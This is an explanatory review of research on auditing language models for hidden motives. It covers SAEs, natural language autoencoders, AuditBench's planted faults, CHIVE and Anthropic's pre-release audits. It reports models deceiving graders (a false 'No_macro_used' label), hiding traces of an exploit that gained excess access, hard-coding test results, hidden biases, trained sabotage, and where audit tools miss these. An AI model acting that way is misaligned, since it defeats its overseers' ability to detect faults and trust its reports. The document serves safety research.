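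The best-performing team needed one researcher and 90 minutes to find the documents. The researcher prompted the model with "The assistant is an AI model with potentially concerning behaviors" and looked through the active SAE features. One feature was most active on training text about reward-model errors.

### Is the SAE only a search engine?

An ordinary semantic search found the incriminating documents just as well as this method, which had at first seemed to extract information that the model contained but did not output. The search ranks training documents by how close their meaning is to a query, and the researchers used the same sentence as the query. The sentence and the documents are both about AI systems with unintended behaviour, so finding one from the other doesn't require looking inside the model.

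On a harder query, the SAE connected a behaviour to its cause where a text search couldn't. When the researchers searched the data for a chocolate omelette recipe, they got more recipes. But when the model wrote such a recipe, the active SAE features included some for reward-model errors as well as the expected ones for cooking. The researchers switched the reward-model error features on and off, and showed that they helped cause the model to add chocolate.

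People can play the game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic therefore built an agent that could play it repeatedly, using chat, data analysis and interpretability tools. A single agent won 13% of the time and often fixated on an early idea. When many agents worked in parallel and an outer loop combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. If runs were independent, the chance of at least one success in four would be 1 − 0.87⁴, or 43%, so much of the gain may come from more attempts. The researchers also developed the agent on the same game, which may have inflated both figures.

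Semantic search and interpretability tools were the most important for winning. But according to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, agents succeeded with an SAE trained on the organism's own data and failed with one whose training data left out the invented documents. The first SAE may have worked mainly as a complicated way to search those documents. That would limit its value in an audit, since anyone who has the incriminating documents can search them directly. An SAE may also lack features for ideas that are rare in its training text or that a model combines from many documents.

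### NLAs without the training data

In 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried natural language autoencoders (NLAs) on the same kind of organism. They trained an NLA and an SAE on generic text without the invented documents. The auditor was an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6, which they chose because it didn't know about the original game. To win, the agent had to show in its report that the model knew its odd behaviours exploited documented reward-model errors. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the reports, using a rubric that the researchers had adjusted until Opus's grades matched their own on 22 reports.

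Anthropic's announcement gives the success rates without access to training data, and the paper describes how the other conditions compared.

| Training data the agent could search | Effect of NLAs | Effect of SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12–15% success, against under 3% without NLAs | No reliable help |
| All of it | Higher success | No reliable help |
| Pretraining text only, including the invented documents | No benefit, because search alone worked well | No reliable help |

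In a typical successful run without the data, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe and then ran the NLA over the response. Some of the NLA's descriptions called the behaviour a case of "known reward model biases". The SAE had features for particular habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for reward-model errors in general.

Agents with only the pretraining text did better than agents with all the data. The first group often searched for "reward model" and found the invented documents almost at once. The second group assumed the fault came from later training and mostly searched there. An agent's search strategy therefore mattered at least as much as the amount of data it could search.

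The result is good evidence that an NLA can help find a hidden motive, but the set-up favoured the NLA. It started as a copy of the organism, so its weights already contained knowledge of the invented documents, and some of what it wrote about reward-model errors may have come from those weights instead of the activation. The researchers describe this as drawing out the organism's latent knowledge, which is fair for an audit, since an auditor with the weights could do the same. Testing an NLA that started from ordinary Haiku would show how much the activations contributed.

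The other advantage was the choice of layer. Earlier work had located a feature for reward-model errors just before the middle of the model, so the researchers trained the NLA there. NLAs trained two-thirds of the way through the model, where the researchers trained their other Claude NLAs, often mentioned particular habits but not reward models. An auditor of an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose.

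NLAs also didn't significantly increase the number of odd behaviours agents found. They mainly helped an agent connect a behaviour it had already noticed to the underlying motive. Even with an NLA, at least 85% of the audits without training data failed.

### Fifty-six models with planted faults

A test on one model with a planted fault can't show whether a tool works on other faults. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, planted 14 hidden behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, including flattery, invented citations and a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They planted each behaviour in two ways, using either example conversations or documents describing it, and used two methods to train the resulting models not to confess. This gave 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

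The investigator was an agent running Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model under investigation, and in most set-ups it also had one extra tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right. Each set-up had 896 runs, 16 per model.

Several of the tools prompt the model in unusual ways. Prefilling supplies the first words of the model's answer, user sampling makes the model write the user's next message, and text completion has it continue plain text outside the chat format. The researchers tested each method with and without a helper model that wrote many varied prompts.

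| Added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with helper | 58.0% |
| User sampling, with helper | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with helper | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Results from Petri, a program that runs many test conversations | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

Honesty steering was one of five tools that read or changed the model's internals. The others were SAEs, activation oracles, a second kind of steering, and the logit lens, which converts activations into vocabulary scores. The average effect of these five depended on how the researchers had trained the model:

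| How they planted the behaviour | How they trained against confession | Average change from adding an internals tool |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Examples of good answers | +6.7 points |
| Conversations | Examples of good answers | Less than 1 point |
| Documents | Good answers, plus confessions to avoid | −3.5 points |
| Conversations | Good answers, plus confessions to avoid | −3.8 points |

Honesty steering accounts for much of the poor average. By these figures, the other four tools together did about 3 points better than ordinary chat across all the models. Activation oracles and the second kind of steering helped most, while SAEs and the logit lens helped little.

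Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that the agent does best with tools that only converse. But their advantage over the internals tools comes partly from the helper model, since the same prompting methods did no better than ordinary chat without it. The SAE, logit lens and activation oracle also ran on 50 generic prompts rather than on the answers that had made the agent suspicious, whereas agents in the NLA experiment could examine the response in which they had just noticed an odd habit. AuditBench is therefore strong evidence about these versions of the tools, but weaker evidence about inspecting model internals in general.

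Which tools helped depended on the hidden behaviour. One model was sceptical of proposals to regulate AI. The agent identified this in 1 of 16 runs with ordinary chat, compared with 8 with an SAE, 14 with an activation oracle and 15 with assisted prefilling or text completion. Another behaviour was giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. None of the internals tools helped the agent find it. With assisted user sampling, the models wrote messages from users who claimed to work at Anthropic, and the agent identified the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs.

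### When good evidence doesn't help the agent

Some tools produced relevant evidence that the agent failed to use. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. In two-thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never tried it. When the agent could prefill the start of the model's response, it often supplied words that the model would probably have written anyway.

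A tool can also distract the agent. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent then spent its time investigating those faults. Agents that read Petri's summaries asked the model about a third as many questions as agents with only chat. They found some behaviours more often but missed others that ordinary chat would have revealed.

Even a relevant feature may not lead to the right guess. One model wrote the expected test results directly into its code when it couldn't solve a programming problem. The SAE's output included a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agents asked generic questions about puzzles and coding. Scoring only whether a tool's output contains a useful clue would not reveal this failure.

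More capable agents may make fewer of these mistakes. Haiku 4.5 was a small model even when the benchmark came out, and Sheshadri and colleagues think the gap may narrow.

### Faults that nobody planted

Planted faults may be unusually easy to detect from a model's internals, because training on one narrow behaviour can leave unusual content in the model's activations even when the prompt is unrelated. In the secret-word task, for example, an auditor can search the activations at the start of the assistant's turn for concepts that appear nowhere in the conversation.

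Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested tools on behaviours that nobody had planted. Their program, CHIVE, collected 30 responses to each of tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real users. A language model picked out unexpected behaviours, and an agent investigated each one by editing the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and measuring how often the behaviour still occurred.

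In one case, Gemma 3 27B gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 responses when explaining a function that generates random numbers. The function's parameters were called "max" and "min", but "max" wasn't the highest number the function could return. When the agent renamed them "a" and "b", the model made the error in only 1 of 30 responses.

The researchers turned these experiments into a prediction task. Claude Opus 4.8 received the original transcript and a claim that a particular edit would change the behaviour, then estimated the probability that the claim was true. A claim counted as true if the edit had changed the rate of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if it had changed the rate by at most 15. In some versions, Opus could also make up to five calls to an activation oracle, an NLA or an SAE.

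None of the tools improved on reading the transcript alone, for either Gemma or Qwen3-8B. The result was the same with GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro as the predictor, and after Claude Fable 5 tuned each tool's prompts and settings overnight. All four researchers had helped develop activation oracles, and three had worked on NLAs, so inexperience with the tools is unlikely to explain the result.

The tools changed some answers. Sometimes their output revealed an association that the model had memorised, but at other times it missed the relevant information or misled Opus. NLA descriptions usually mentioned both the concept that the edit changed and the behaviour, but they stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the claims whose edit had changed the behaviour. In the random-number example, Opus needed to know whether the names "max" and "min" caused the error. Finding them in an activation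 gave it no new information, because they were already in the prompt.

A single activation may not contain the information needed to tell whether a misleading hint caused a wrong answer. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* includes this task as a test. Scores stopped improving after the first 100 rounds of training, and a better natural language autoencoder did not raise them. The paper suggests that activations may carry little information about what the model would have done with a different prompt.

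The experiment excluded patching and steering because they come close to running the test Opus had to predict, so its result is not evidence against tools that intervene. Anyone who can run the model can edit the prompt, and a full CHIVE investigation costs only $1 to $2. Karvonen and colleagues see the result mainly as a warning for questions that no edit can settle, such as whether an unspoken suspicion of being tested changed what a model did.

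Researchers also trained models to predict how edits would change the models' own behaviour. The trained models became about as accurate as Opus reading the transcript. But a different model trained on the same data predicted the first model's behaviour equally well. This counts against the view that models have privileged access to the causes of their own behaviour, at least with this kind of training.

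### Could someone have guessed the cause?

Defenders of NLAs can reply that the main use of these tools is to suggest explanations, not to judge them. Karvonen and colleagues looked at the four published cases in which NLAs had suggested a cause for something Opus 4.6 did, including the early version's switches into Russian. They found that Opus could guess each cause from only a written description of the behaviour that left the cause out.

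That weakens the cases as evidence for NLAs but doesn't show the NLAs were useless. The researchers already knew the causes when they wrote the descriptions, which may have made the guessing easier. An investigator with several plausible guesses also has to decide which to check first, and the repeated references to Russian gave a reason to start with the training data. A fairer test would give investigators the same behaviours with and without an NLA and measure how long they took to find the cause.

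### Audits before release

Anthropic has used NLAs in its own audits of new models. In most of the published examples, other evidence confirms part of what the NLA suggested:

| Model | What the NLA suggested | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | It switched languages because it took the user for a foreign speaker | Researchers found training examples with translated prompts and untranslated answers |
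| Claude Opus 4.6 | It trusted its own sum over a faulty tool's | An attribution graph showed the same |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | It kept giving a wrong answer that it had memorised | Researchers already suspected this, and traced the behaviour to training data |
| Claude Mythos Preview | It added a false label to mislead a grader | The label is in the transcript, but the motive isn't |
| Early Claude Mythos Preview | It removed traces of an exploit to avoid detection | The removal is on record, but the motive isn't |
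| Claude Opus 4.8, during training | It was thinking about a grader | Neither the prompt nor the output mentions grading |

The false label was a variable called "No_macro_used". Mythos Preview set it to true in a script that used macros, which its instructions forbade. The exploit was a way to gain more access to a computer system than the model was supposed to have. A reader who saw only the transcript could object to both actions. The NLA added an account of the motive, which matters because the same action could come from a mistake or from an attempt to deceive.

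Motives are also the hardest part to confirm. The experiment in which editing "reward" to "penalty" changed Opus 4.6's choices supports the general idea that a model can respond to a grader without mentioning it, but it doesn't establish why Mythos Preview added the label. Karvonen and colleagues note that in the system cards (the reports published with its models) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic mostly hedges when it uses interpretability on questions like this.

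The number of descriptions needed to cover a long transcript also limits these audits. To reduce it, Bazzani and Mossing tried averaging the activations over many tokens and describing the average. In their test, a tool was broken and Qwen3-8B made up the missing information. Averaging helped the NLA reveal the fabrication as long as the averaging window stayed within the made-up passage. But it made secret words harder to find, because these show up mostly at the start of the assistant's turn. An auditor who doesn't know what kind of fault to expect would therefore need to try several window sizes.

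Most of an audit still consists of testing what the model does. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, ran a blind test of a lighter version of Anthropic's audit, without tools for looking inside the model. They trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage work at Anthropic and mixed them with two harmless versions. Petri produced about 2,100 transcripts, and a researcher had two hours to identify the saboteurs from the results.

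The researcher classified all five models correctly. Petri's summaries and average scores revealed only one of the three saboteurs. For the other two, the ratings of individual transcripts almost always flagged the sabotage, but it was no longer visible once the program combined thousands of ratings. The researcher found it by reading the highest-scoring transcripts. Treutlein and colleagues hadn't trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing, so the test doesn't show that the audit would catch a model that hides its sabotage.
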